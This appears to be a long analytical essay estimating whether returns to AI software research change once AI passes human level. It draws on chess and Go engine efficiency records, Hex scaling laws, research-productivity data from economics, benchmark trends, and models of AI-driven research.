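Over 25 years, better chess programming cut the computing power needed to play just below the level of the best humans by a factor of about 800, and the computing power needed to play far above that level by a factor of tens of millions. A barrier at human level would have produced the opposite pattern. The two factors differ partly because programmers designed engines for the computers of their day, and old designs make poor use of much faster machines.

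### The jump in 2020

In 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced much of the hand-written code that judged positions with a small neural network, a method called NNUE, and measured efficiency rose abruptly. Erdil and colleagues allowed for this by including sudden upward jumps in the random part of their model, but jumps this large were rare even in their simulations.

The fit uses one β and one λ for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether either changed after developers adopted neural networks. Either may have changed, because developers who had spent years adjusting hand-written rules could now work on the design and training of networks, which gave them new ways to improve their programs.

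In the law of motion, a jump moves the software further up the same difficulty curve, where progress is slower, so a slowdown after the jump would not by itself show that β had risen. If NNUE was worth 99 points, or one doubling, and testing stayed the same, the pace should fall by 28% with β constant at 0.476. Only a larger fall would be evidence that β had risen. If the pace held steady, the new method had probably made further improvement easier.

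One statistical check bears on this indirectly. Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to the first 80% of the data, including the jump, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The later data were about 16 times as probable under their model, in which testing affects progress, as under one in which it has no effect (λ = 0). So the law of motion still had some predictive power after the change of method. But this check did not compare different values of β, and Erdil and colleagues call the model's advantage slight.

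This record can't distinguish a one-off jump from the start of a new regime, and fitting the later years separately would help little. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, an r estimated from the last fifth of the data would have a standard error of about 0.34. A change would then be clear only if r had risen from 0.83 to about 1.6 or fallen almost to zero.

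Fishtest also doesn't count some of the effort behind the jump. Yu Nasu had developed NNUE in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so the Stockfish tests cover only the last part of that work.

### Chess before machines passed people

An estimate of r from the decades when chess programs were weaker than people would make the Stockfish figure far more informative. Good records of output exist for that period. The top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, according to data collected in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). During those years, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov (in 1997), and programs on ordinary computers overtook the best humans some years later.

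The ratings kept rising at the same pace afterwards. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts the leading program at about 2,900 at the end of 2006 and 3,558 in July 2020, again a gain of just under 50 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fits a straight line to the ratings and finds one notable break, a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of ordinary progress. A new engine took the lead that year, just as the Swedish association moved to faster computers.

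A straight line in the ratings through human level rules out a sudden barrier there. It doesn't show that β stayed constant, because the ratings reflect both better software and faster computers, and the effort put into the software was also changing.

Software's contribution can be roughly separated from that of faster computers. By Grace's noisy estimates, about half of the progress up to 2013 came from hardware, which leaves about 25 points a year for software. From 2013 to 2021, Stockfish gained 379 points between versions 3 and 13, or 47 a year. hippke attributes only half of that gain to software, because Stockfish 3 gains 189 points with eight times the computing power. But the public list already rates all engines on equivalent hardware, so the whole 379 should count as software. If so, software improved about twice as fast well above human level as it had while approaching it.

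That could mean that chess programming got no harder, or that it got harder while effort grew enormously. To tell which, suppose that software in the middle of the later period was eight doublings better than in the middle of the earlier one, and that its pace, in doublings a year, was twice as high. With the same exponents in both periods, the law of motion requires:

(growth in effort)^λ = 2 × 2^(8β)

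If Stockfish's values for λ and β apply, effort must have grown about 5,000-fold. Such a large increase is plausible because Fishtest uses many volunteers' computers, whereas programmers in the 1990s mostly tested on their own machines. But nobody recorded how many tests they ran. If effort grew only 500-fold, the same equation gives a β of 0.31 and an r of about 1.25. A tenfold error in the estimated growth of effort would therefore change whether returns across human level were above or below the threshold.

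The exponent for chess therefore can't be compared below and above human level. Grace had the same problem in all six fields of the survey, and collected mostly data on outputs because inputs are harder to measure. For example, it is hard to find out how many hours a programmer worked, or what share of a program's ideas came from other people.

Programmers kept finding ways to play champion-level chess with less computation long after machines first reached that level. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 specially built chess chips, but *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on a 486, a type of home computer sold in 1994, and that the total gain from better algorithms was two to three orders of magnitude.

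### Learning Go with and without human games

Go programs stayed much weaker than people for longer than chess programs did. Grace reports that they improved by about one stone a year for three decades, a stone being the unit of handicap given to weaker players. Then in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had first learned from thousands of human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned by playing against itself, starting from random play. In each game, a neural network suggested moves and a search looked ahead to see where they led. The network was then trained to predict the search's choices and the game's winner. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero quickly surpassed human play and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. An intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, was already more than 1,000 Elo points stronger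 than the one that played Lee.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on games between strong human players. It predicted human moves better than the network that learned from its own games, and at first it was the stronger player, but the self-play network overtook it within a day. Human level was a special threshold only for the network that imitated people, because it learned from human moves. The self-play network passed through that level as it kept improving.

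On DeepMind's chart of rating against days of training, the rating rises quickly at first and then more slowly. This needn't mean that superhuman Go is harder to learn, because each doubling of total computation takes longer than the last. Computation doubles in one day after day 1 but takes 20 days to double after day 20. A program that gained a fixed number of points per doubling would show the same flattening wherever human level happened to be.

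AlphaGo Zero's curve shows what one program gains from more computation. KataGo is more useful for measuring the returns to better software above human level. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's method, with the equivalent of 1.4 years of computation on a single graphics processor, compared with 74 years for ELF OpenGo. That is a 50-fold gain in training efficiency, or 5.6 doublings, at a strength above any human's. Computer vision, where efficiency doubled every nine months, took more than four years to improve as much.

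Much of the gain came from general techniques. KataGo plays most moves quickly and searches deeply only on a random quarter of them, which produces more finished games from the same computation. Another technique trains the network to predict who will own each point of the board at the end, which helps it learn which regions decided a game. In Wu's tests, predicting ownership was still improving the network's learning at the end of runs that reached roughly professional strength.

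KataGo shows that large improvements were still easy to find above human level, but not how quickly they were running out. ELF's developers had reproduced an existing method without trying to reduce the computation it needed, so the first reductions may have been unusually easy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* puts KataGo's third major run at 6,730 processor-days and a later network at 15,881 or more, about 13 and 31 times the computation of the original run. The later runs also changed the software, so they don't isolate the effect of the added computation or of the software changes.

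*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo, which did so by luring it into serious blunders, without being good at Go in general. This result is a reason for caution about Elo ratings, which are based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. A program can play far better than every human on average and still have weaknesses that its rating doesn't reflect.

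### Where the curves bend

The cleanest curves come from Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks by AlphaGo Zero's general method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played them against each other in about 700 million games. The program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so the top of the scale is known exactly.

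Jones took the best network trained with each amount of computation. On every board, the strength of these networks starts at random play, rises in a nearly straight line and then levels off at perfect play. On that line, ten times the computation adds about 500 points. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Jones looked for sudden spikes, which might indicate that a network had learned some key idea, and found none.

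*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so a straight line of this kind means that the underlying strength is a power law in computation, with a constant exponent.

Jones didn't mark human level on the curves, but if the best human players fall anywhere between random and perfect play, they fall on the straight part. The curves for older programs did bend, but at less meaningful points.

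| Program | Computation spent on | Points per doubling | Where the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle (chess, 1970s) | Playing | About 77 | Above 2,000 points, well below the best humans |
| MoGo and Pachi (Go, around 2008–2011) | Playing | Around 100 | While still at amateur strength |
| Houdini 3 and Stockfish 8 (chess, 2010s) | Playing | Falls steadily | Throughout, with no break at human level |
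| Jones's networks (Hex) | Training | About 150 | At perfect play |

Ken Thompson, who designed the chess machine Belle, played versions of it that searched to different depths against each other. According to Grace, each extra level of depth added about 200 rating points until the gains began to slow. Anyone extrapolating from that slowdown would have predicted that machines would struggle to reach champion level, but programmers overcame it with better methods and faster computers.

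The same pattern appears within a single experiment on Hex. Each network improves for a while and then levels off, and the straight line exists only because larger networks continue the improvement. A forecaster who watches only one design can easily mistake its limits for the difficulty of the problem.

The trends in these records bend where a particular method stops producing gains or where the game leaves little room for better play, and none bends at human strength. This is good evidence that human level is not special in the relation between computation and playing strength. It is weaker evidence about β, which describes how hard it is to find better software. The Stockfish and KataGo records are more relevant to β.

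Jones also found that computation spent on training can replace computation spent on playing. A network trained with ten times as much computation needs about 15 times less during play to perform equally well. Some of Stockfish's jump in 2020 may have come from this kind of substitution. The neural network made the engine more efficient during play, but Erdil and colleagues' measure of efficiency leaves out the computation used to train it.

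### What games leave out

Because the rules of a game never change, a program can play millions of realistic games against itself (KataGo's main run used 4.2 million), and a developer can test an idea with little compute. In AI research, a single full-scale test of an idea may occupy a large share of a company's computers for weeks. Extrapolating from returns measured on Stockfish assumes that experiments will still need little compute as the system improves.

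Every game also ends with an undisputed result. Self-play uses this result as its training signal, which stays equally accurate however strong the players become. Few tasks outside games provide such a signal.

Games also limit how strong a player can become. In Hex, strength stops rising at perfect play. Chess has no known limit below perfect play, and engines are still improving, but the gain from extra computation is already shrinking. Some of the difficulty measured at the top of chess may arise because few mistakes are left to correct. If AI research has a comparable ceiling, nobody knows where it is, so a slowdown near the top of a game can't be used to predict one in AI research.

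People designed the learning methods throughout. AlphaGo Zero improved itself in a limited sense, since each stronger network produced better games for the next one to learn from. But its learning procedure stayed as its programmers had written it. Getting stronger at Go didn't help it find a better procedure, whereas a system that got better at AI research might be able to find one.

Stockfish's developers have been much weaker players than their program throughout the record, and this has mattered surprisingly little. They don't need to understand why a change helps, because Fishtest counts wins in test games. Human designers of other superhuman systems could lose much more of their effectiveness if they had to judge for themselves whether a change was an improvement.

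## Reasons to expect the same exponent above human level

None of the curves from games bent at human strength. This is what we should expect if the difficulty of the next improvement depends only on the problem, for example on the physics of a chip or on how rare better programs are among all possible ones. The ability of the best human depends instead on how primate brains happened to evolve. Unless something connects the two, human ability is an arbitrary point on the scale of difficulty, and it would be a coincidence if the difficulty exponent, β, changed there.

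Human level also isn't a single point, because AI passes people at different tasks at different times. Suppose there are ten equally important kinds of work, and AI passes the experts in one more of them each time software quality doubles. If the exponent β rises from 1 to 1.5 in each kind of work once AI passes the experts, the average β rises by only 0.05 per doubling, so the trend changes gradually.

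This is a good argument about the level of the system, but it doesn't cover a change of designer. Like the law of motion, it treats a problem's difficulty and the designer's ability as separate factors, and they may not be. Suppose a designer's odds of success halve each time a problem gets one grade harder. On a problem three grades above the designer's own level, the chance of success is 11%, and one grade further up it is 6%, so a single grade nearly halves the pace. For a designer seven grades abler, the chances on the same two problems are 94% and 89%, so the extra grade hardly slows progress. A β measured from the first designer would therefore be much too high for the second, at least until the second had run out of problems it finds easy.

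The error could be in the opposite direction if AI designers have weaknesses that people lack. In either case, difficulty depends partly on who is working on the problem, so the arbitrary-point argument supports only half of the extrapolation.

### How steady the exponent has been elsewhere

Other technologies have much longer records than AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, 2020) report that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They divide a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers behind it, which they estimate from research spending and the wages of graduates. β is the rate at which this ratio falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips, the ratio falls by about 7% a year while density grows by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2.

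In the 2017 draft of the paper, Bloom and colleagues give the same exponent for several fields. They set the duplication exponent, λ, to 1, so r is 1/β.

| Field | Period | Growth in research effort | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed firms, by sales | Three decades from 1980 | 4-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 3.4 | 0.3 |
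| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | 3.8–6.3 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |

The ranges for crops depend on whether research on pesticides and other crop protection counts as effort. Part of the spread between fields comes from the units, because doubling an acre's yield is a far larger achievement than doubling the number of transistors on a chip. But β is above zero in nearly every case. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate that followed, Clancy finds considerable consensus about what such data show.

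Chip density doubled about 21 times over this period, at one doubling every two years. That is a three-million-fold improvement and far more than the 8 or 9 doublings that forecasters of an intelligence explosion need. This range makes chips look like the best support for a constant exponent, but the data can't show whether β was constant, because Bloom and colleagues assumed that density grew by 35% a year throughout. They mention claims that Moore's law has recently slowed but set them aside, since a slowdown would only strengthen their conclusion that research is getting harder. A slowdown would, however, matter a great deal for whether β was constant. If the doubling time had lengthened from two years to three over one decade while effort kept growing at its usual rate, β for that decade would have been about 0.38, nearly twice the average.

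The choice of firms affects the estimate of β as much. For chips, β is about 0.14 when research effort is counted narrowly but 0.39 when only Intel's research is counted, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and its budget grew much faster than the industry's.

The figures for the whole economy allow a rough check on sub-periods. By the 2000s, research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, 8-fold since the 1960s, and only 1.7-fold since the 1980s. If growth ran at about 1.5% a year throughout, these figures imply a β of 3.6 up to the 1960s, 5.2 from the 1960s to the 1980s, and 1.8 after that. Growth wasn't that steady, and it also depends on recessions and other things unrelated to research, so the exact values mean little. Still, the exponent seems to have varied by a factor of two or three over a period that forecasters might summarize with a single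 average.

In medicine, even the direction of the trend in research productivity changed. Cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s. Then the years of life saved per 100,000 people by each clinical trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. For new drugs, growth per researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 it was 5-fold lower than in 1970. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. The long records are therefore strong evidence that β is positive, but much weaker evidence that it stays the same for decades.

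### Many small steps

Hanson argues that progress should nonetheless be smooth. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* he says that innovation consists mostly of many small, fairly independent advances, so even the rare large ones add little to the total. He expects the same of intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that academic fields are often reduced to a few simple essences, whereas organisms and industries improve through many small changes. He also points out that citations are concentrated on a few papers to about the same degree in most disciplines, which would be surprising if some fields depended on rare breakthroughs much more than others.

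If a year's progress comes from about 100 independent improvements of equal size, chance makes the yearly total vary by around 10%, compared with around 50% if it comes from four. AI research has thousands of contributors, so it is probably closer to the first case.

But averaging removes only the variation that is independent from one improvement to the next. If something makes every improvement harder at once, progress slows as much with a hundred small steps as with four large ones. Hanson's argument is therefore evidence against one-off jumps, but little evidence about changes that affect every improvement. He also makes an exception for what he calls meta-innovation, or changes in how people innovate. Meta-innovation has been very lumpy, with almost none for most of history and then at least four events that each brought a huge amount. Handing research over to AI would change how innovation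 is done, so by Hanson's own account it falls under this exception.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) tested how common large jumps are. The group collected 38 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings, and calculated how many years of earlier progress each new record represented. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. About 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind, and they made up about 14% of the total progress in an average trend. The group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rates for ordinary technologies are probably lower. Neither of its AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, contained a jump of even ten years.

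Lasting changes of pace were more common. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts a fairly sharp one in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change of pace coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The changes were large:

- The highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987 and by 5.7 a year afterwards.
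- The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 after them.
- Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

A change of pace doesn't necessarily mean the exponent changed, because effort may have changed too. Physicists rushed into superconductors after the discoveries of 1986 and 1987. A 14-fold faster pace needs 14 times the effort if λ is 1, or nearly 200 times if λ is 0.5. AI Impacts didn't measure effort, so its data can't show whether progress sped up because more researchers joined or because the problem became less difficult. But the earlier slow progress came from the materials physicists had been searching, rather than from the problem itself. They had understood the standard theory of 1957 to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, and within two years of finding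 a new family of materials they had passed 120 kelvin.

### Fields that stalled

These records may make progress look steadier than it usually is. Economists need decades of data to estimate an exponent, and people tend to keep funding and measuring a technology only while it improves. Suppose difficulty rises steeply in 40 of 100 technologies, and their research programmes close within a few years. A later study that requires four decades of data will include only the other 60, in which difficulty rose gently.

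Part of the evidence from Bloom and colleagues has this problem. Their main sample of firms leaves out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank, on the grounds that shrinking isn't a result of innovation. Over three decades this leaves 469 firms. When they put the others back in and count their growth as 1% a year, the sample grows to 986. The estimated fall in research productivity changes little, from 9-fold to 8-fold, which is reassuring. But a firm whose research had stopped producing anything would still count as growing by 1% a year.

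Grace's data include two famous stalls. Nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly 4,000 years. The second stall is a closer parallel to forecasts of explosive growth. The Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Roughly a decade before that date, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which was apparently about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The warship data end around when the curve should have broken down, so a study of that series alone would have found smooth acceleration to the last point.

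Neither stall measures β. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, and shipbuilders had little reason to spend money on beating it. AI companies have strong reasons to continue. But forecasters are studying AI because it has kept improving, so the lack of a stall so far is weaker evidence than it would be for a technology picked at random.

### Passing experts without slowing

The most direct evidence is that overall AI progress hasn't slowed, even though AI systems now outperform experts on some tests. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Between these dates it rose by about 9, then 12, then 16 points a year. If improvement became much harder wherever AI overtook people, the index should have started to flatten as AI overtook them on one test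 after another.

A moderate rise in difficulty would flatten the index's trend if research effort kept growing at the same rate, but faster growth in effort could hide it. Suppose software quality doubles 1.5 times a year while research effort doubles once a year, so r, the number of quality doublings per doubling of effort, is 1.5. AI assistance then adds another half a doubling a year to effort. With unchanged exponents, progress should speed up. If it stays at 1.5 doublings a year, r has dropped to 1, although the line on the chart is still straight. Both computing power and AI assistance have grown quickly since 2023, and nobody outside the companies knows how much effective effort has risen. The index therefore rules out a sudden halt in progress, but not a moderate rise in β.

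The comparison is sharper in mathematics, because AI can be tested both on problems with known answers and on problems that no one has solved. Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems with known answers. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

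The same month, Epoch published a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from 652 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A system gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and must write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and that the other four systems tested solved none.

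The system solves nearly everything that people have solved and hardly anything that they haven't, but this could happen without a barrier at human level. Bloom picked these unsolved problems because they seemed the most difficult and interesting of those still open. By then, AI systems had been working on Erdős problems for more than a year and had already solved some of the easier ones. Any set of problems that remains unsolved after everyone has tried will produce low scores at first, whether or not improvement is getting harder.

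A rough calculation shows that the contrast is weak evidence about the exponent. The Elo formula, with each problem treated as an opponent, puts GPT-6 Astra about 640 points above the Tier 4 problems, where it scored 97.6%, and about 610 points below the Erdős problems, where it solved two out of 68. The Erdős problems are therefore about 1,250 points harder. Scores on Tier 4 rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, a gain of about 1,150 points. If the exponents hold and effort keeps growing as it did, the best system should solve half of the Erdős set after about seven more months. If each point becomes twice as hard to gain, it will take about 15 months. Both cases start from the same two solutions in September 2026, because the gap between the scores measures how much harder the Erdős problems are, while β affects how long systems take to get from one set to the other.

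The same formula explains why steady progress can look abrupt. As a system improves from 600 points below a set of problems to 600 points above, the share it solves rises from about 3% to about 97%. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2026 that many mathematicians regard recent results as a phase transition in what AI can do in their field. Either steady improvement or a real acceleration could create that impression.

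The Elo comparison assumes that problems within a set are about equally hard, but Epoch's further attempts suggest they are not. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets and repeated tries, which raised the total cost from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000. The model disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four. It solved three more at least once but failed every attempt on the other 63. Many of those 63 may therefore be much harder than the average implies.

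The test's format also adds to the difficulty. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a version that a computer could check ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to build up earlier results from scratch. Some failures on the test may come from being unable to write out such a proof within $300.

Later results are slight evidence against a steep rise in difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The 17 include solutions by anyone, by any method and at any cost, so they aren't comparable with a score from single attempts at $300. If they were, going from two solutions to 17 in two months would be a gain of about 400 points, well ahead of the earlier pace.

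### One curve or several

All of these arguments assume that a single curve describes the whole range unless someone finds a reason for a break, but the theory doesn't require this. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls the amount of work it takes to raise a system's intelligence by one unit "recalcitrance". Hoffman explains in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that recalcitrance may have different values at different points. If it stays constant, self-improvement is exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, progress is linear, and if it falls in inverse proportion, intelligence in the model reaches infinity in finite time. A system could pass through all three conditions on the way from well below human level to far above it.

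Defenders of a constant exponent can reply that it is the simplest hypothesis and that a break needs a cause. Yudkowsky can fairly ask anyone who predicts a break exactly at human level why it would come there. But a forecast of an explosion holds only if β has no large, lasting rise anywhere in the next 8 or 9 doublings, and a sceptic can doubt this without saying where the rise would come.

The longer an exponent has stayed constant, the more confidence we can have that it will remain so. If each doubling is a trial in which the exponent might change for good, and we start with no view about how often that happens, then after n doublings without a change, the chance of another m without one is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Computer vision improved by about 13 doublings in a decade. If its exponent had been constant throughout, the chance of another 8.5 doublings without a change would be 14/22.5,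 or 62%. With 21 constant doublings, as in chips, it would be 72%.

These figures are generous, because nobody has shown that the exponent was constant in either record. They also apply only while people remain the designers. Someone with a good theory of why difficulty rises as it does could reasonably be either more confident or less confident than this.

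## Reasons the exponent could change, and whether they apply at human level

Only two of the proposed causes of a break in the trend are related to human ability. AI systems may run out of human examples to learn from once they match the people who supply them, and AI systems that design AI may start to make discoveries that no person could. The other causes depend on the supply of computers, the number of researchers or the arrival of a new way to build AI, so they could take effect at any level of ability.

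Even so, a shortage of computers or a limit on teamwork could start to matter at about the time AI designers reach human level. Companies could then multiply their research labour far faster than their hardware, which none has done before. Yudkowsky wanted a reason why progress should get harder just as AIs take over the research. Either bottleneck would be such a reason, although it is unrelated to how hard the next discovery is.

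### Learning without human examples

Language models learn first by predicting text that people wrote, and then from answers and demonstrations by experts. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. They add that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for superhuman systems. Text could run short at any level of ability, but people run out of better examples to give a system only when it matches them, as happened with the Go network that learned from human games.

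How much this matters depends on how much past progress came from human data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress came from better data. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looks at the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell about 600-fold in seven years. He roughly divides this into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for fitting the software to the hardware and 8 for better data. The last three factors are software progress, and together they give a 100-fold gain, or 6.6 doublings, three of which came from data. Without the gains from data, r would have been about 45% lower for the same research effort. Byrnes didn't check these factors closely, and better data needn't come from people.

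Instead of learning from human examples, a system can make its own attempts and be trained on the ones that pass a check. Recent progress in mathematics and programming relies on this method, and nothing in the method limits it to human level. But the time a check takes varies enormously. Suppose a system solves one in 1,000 of the problems just beyond its ability. If a computer checks each attempt in a second, a success turns up about every 17 minutes. If each check takes a two-week laboratory experiment and the laboratory can run 100 at once, a success turns up about every 20 weeks. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback. AI research lies in between, because small tests take minutes but full-scale ones can take weeks.

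Slow checking slows progress without necessarily raising β. If a checked result takes ten times as long to get as a human example did, and that ratio stays constant, progress slows once but β stays the same. β rises only if checks get slower as systems improve, for example because more capable systems take on longer projects, whose success takes longer to judge. Suppose the wait for a result grows as A^m, and the number of results per month determines research effort. Effort then falls as A^(−m), and the difficulty exponent rises from β to β + λm. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and m is 0.5, the exponent rises to 0.8 and r falls from 1.2 to 0.75.

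This kind of learning can also become easier as a system becomes more capable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a system learns from its successes only if it succeeds often enough. On a problem with five steps, a system that gets each step right half the time succeeds in 3% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in 33%, which gives it about ten times as many successes to learn from.

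So running out of human examples should lower returns in fields where checking is slow, and may leave them unchanged or raise them where checking is quick. The games and the rapid rise in scores on research-level mathematics are good evidence for the fields where checking is quick. There is little evidence for the slow fields, because AI systems have only begun to exceed the experts there.

### Discoveries that people cannot reach

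An AI designer that surpasses every person might find a supply of discoveries that nobody has touched. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, represent possible discoveries as apples hanging at different heights on a tree. People can reach any apple up to height 1, while AI agents can reach only up to height h. Write x for the money spent on each and s for how quickly each finds apples. With apples spread evenly, the share still on the tree is:

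apples left = h · e^(−s_A·x_A − s_H·x_H) + (1 − h) · e^(−s_H·x_H)

The first term is the lower part of the tree, where people and agents both pick, and the second is the upper part, where only people do. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for the agents' height, which has nothing to do with duplication.)

Suppose agents can reach only the lower half of the tree, but find apples there ten times as quickly per dollar as people do. The company should run its agents until they have picked 89% of the apples they can reach, and spend the rest of its money on people. Running the agents again achieves little, because nearly all the remaining apples are out of their reach. People continue at the same proportional rate as before, but from a better starting point. Each new generation of agents therefore produces a one-off jump but doesn't change the human exponent.

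Published results from AI agents fit this pattern. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 77 successive records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. People supplied the deepest changes, such as a training method called Muon that saved 21% in one step, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they produced an 11% improvement that he had not found by hand.

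Cunningham and Shetty estimate, very loosely, that agents in March 2026 could advance such problems as far as a professional would in a week to a month. Those agents are older than GPT-6 Astra, so their successors can probably make more progress.

The equations imply a break exactly at human height. As an agent shorter than a person grows, it gains only the apples that people have left, but once it is taller than a person, it gains every apple that comes within reach, because none have been picked. If people have picked 80% of the apples they can reach, each extra bit of height yields five times as many apples just above human height as just below it.

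That could decide whether self-improvement fades. In the full model, the apples picked by one generation determine the height of the next. Suppose that, on an untouched tree, each gain in height produces enough apples to make the next gain twice as large. If people have already picked 80% of the apples within their reach, the next gain is 40% as large as the last, and the process fades unless people keep adding to it. Once agents grow taller than people, they reach apples nobody has picked, and each gain is twice the last. A forecaster who measured the returns to AI designers just below human level would then predict that self-improvement fades above it, when it would actually accelerate.

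This argument assumes that apples are as plentiful above human reach as below. If they are five times as sparse above it, the advantage disappears. Nobody knows how sparse they are, and Cunningham and Shetty call the self-improving version of their model "just a proof of concept". Human reach also isn't fixed, since people build instruments and theories that let them make discoveries their predecessors could not.

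AI's results on unsolved mathematical problems can't settle whether there is an untouched supply of problems above human reach, because people posed the unsolved ones. Such a supply would also include questions that nobody has thought to ask.

### Gains that appear only as computation grows

Some software improvements save more computation the more computation a company uses. If such improvements produced most past efficiency gains, past values of r will be too high for a period when hardware stays fixed.

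One influential estimate is that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations, but could account for less than a tenfold gain. The innovations' effects also overlapped, so all of them together produced only a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7-fold.

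They then compared designs across a range of model sizes. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time. The Transformer, which replaced them, processes many pieces at once. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Most other innovations saved about the same proportion of computation at every model size.

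Extending these trends to the computation that developers used in 2023 gives much larger gains:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Does it grow with computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| Dividing computation better between larger models and more text | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All the other innovations counted | 2.6-fold | No |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | |

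On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that grow with computation make up 88% of the total. (An earlier version of the study put the total at nearly 7,000-fold, the figure behind the low efficiency return calculated for Tadepalli's model.)

Efficiency can therefore appear to improve without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of Transformer with more computation each year. Its models become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as a slightly simpler Transformer, so by that second measure the rate of progress is zero.

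These numbers are uncertain. The largest networks in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. A 6.5-fold difference from the original estimate remains unexplained, and the study does not cover the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since 2023.

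Forethought used the earlier version of the study to estimate the effect of holding computation fixed. With computation growing as it actually did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With each training run held at 10^18 operations, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Halving the pace of software progress also halves r, which lowers the central estimate for language models from 1.9 to just below 1. Most of the gains on fixed hardware came from the Transformer, so progress would be even slower without another change as important.

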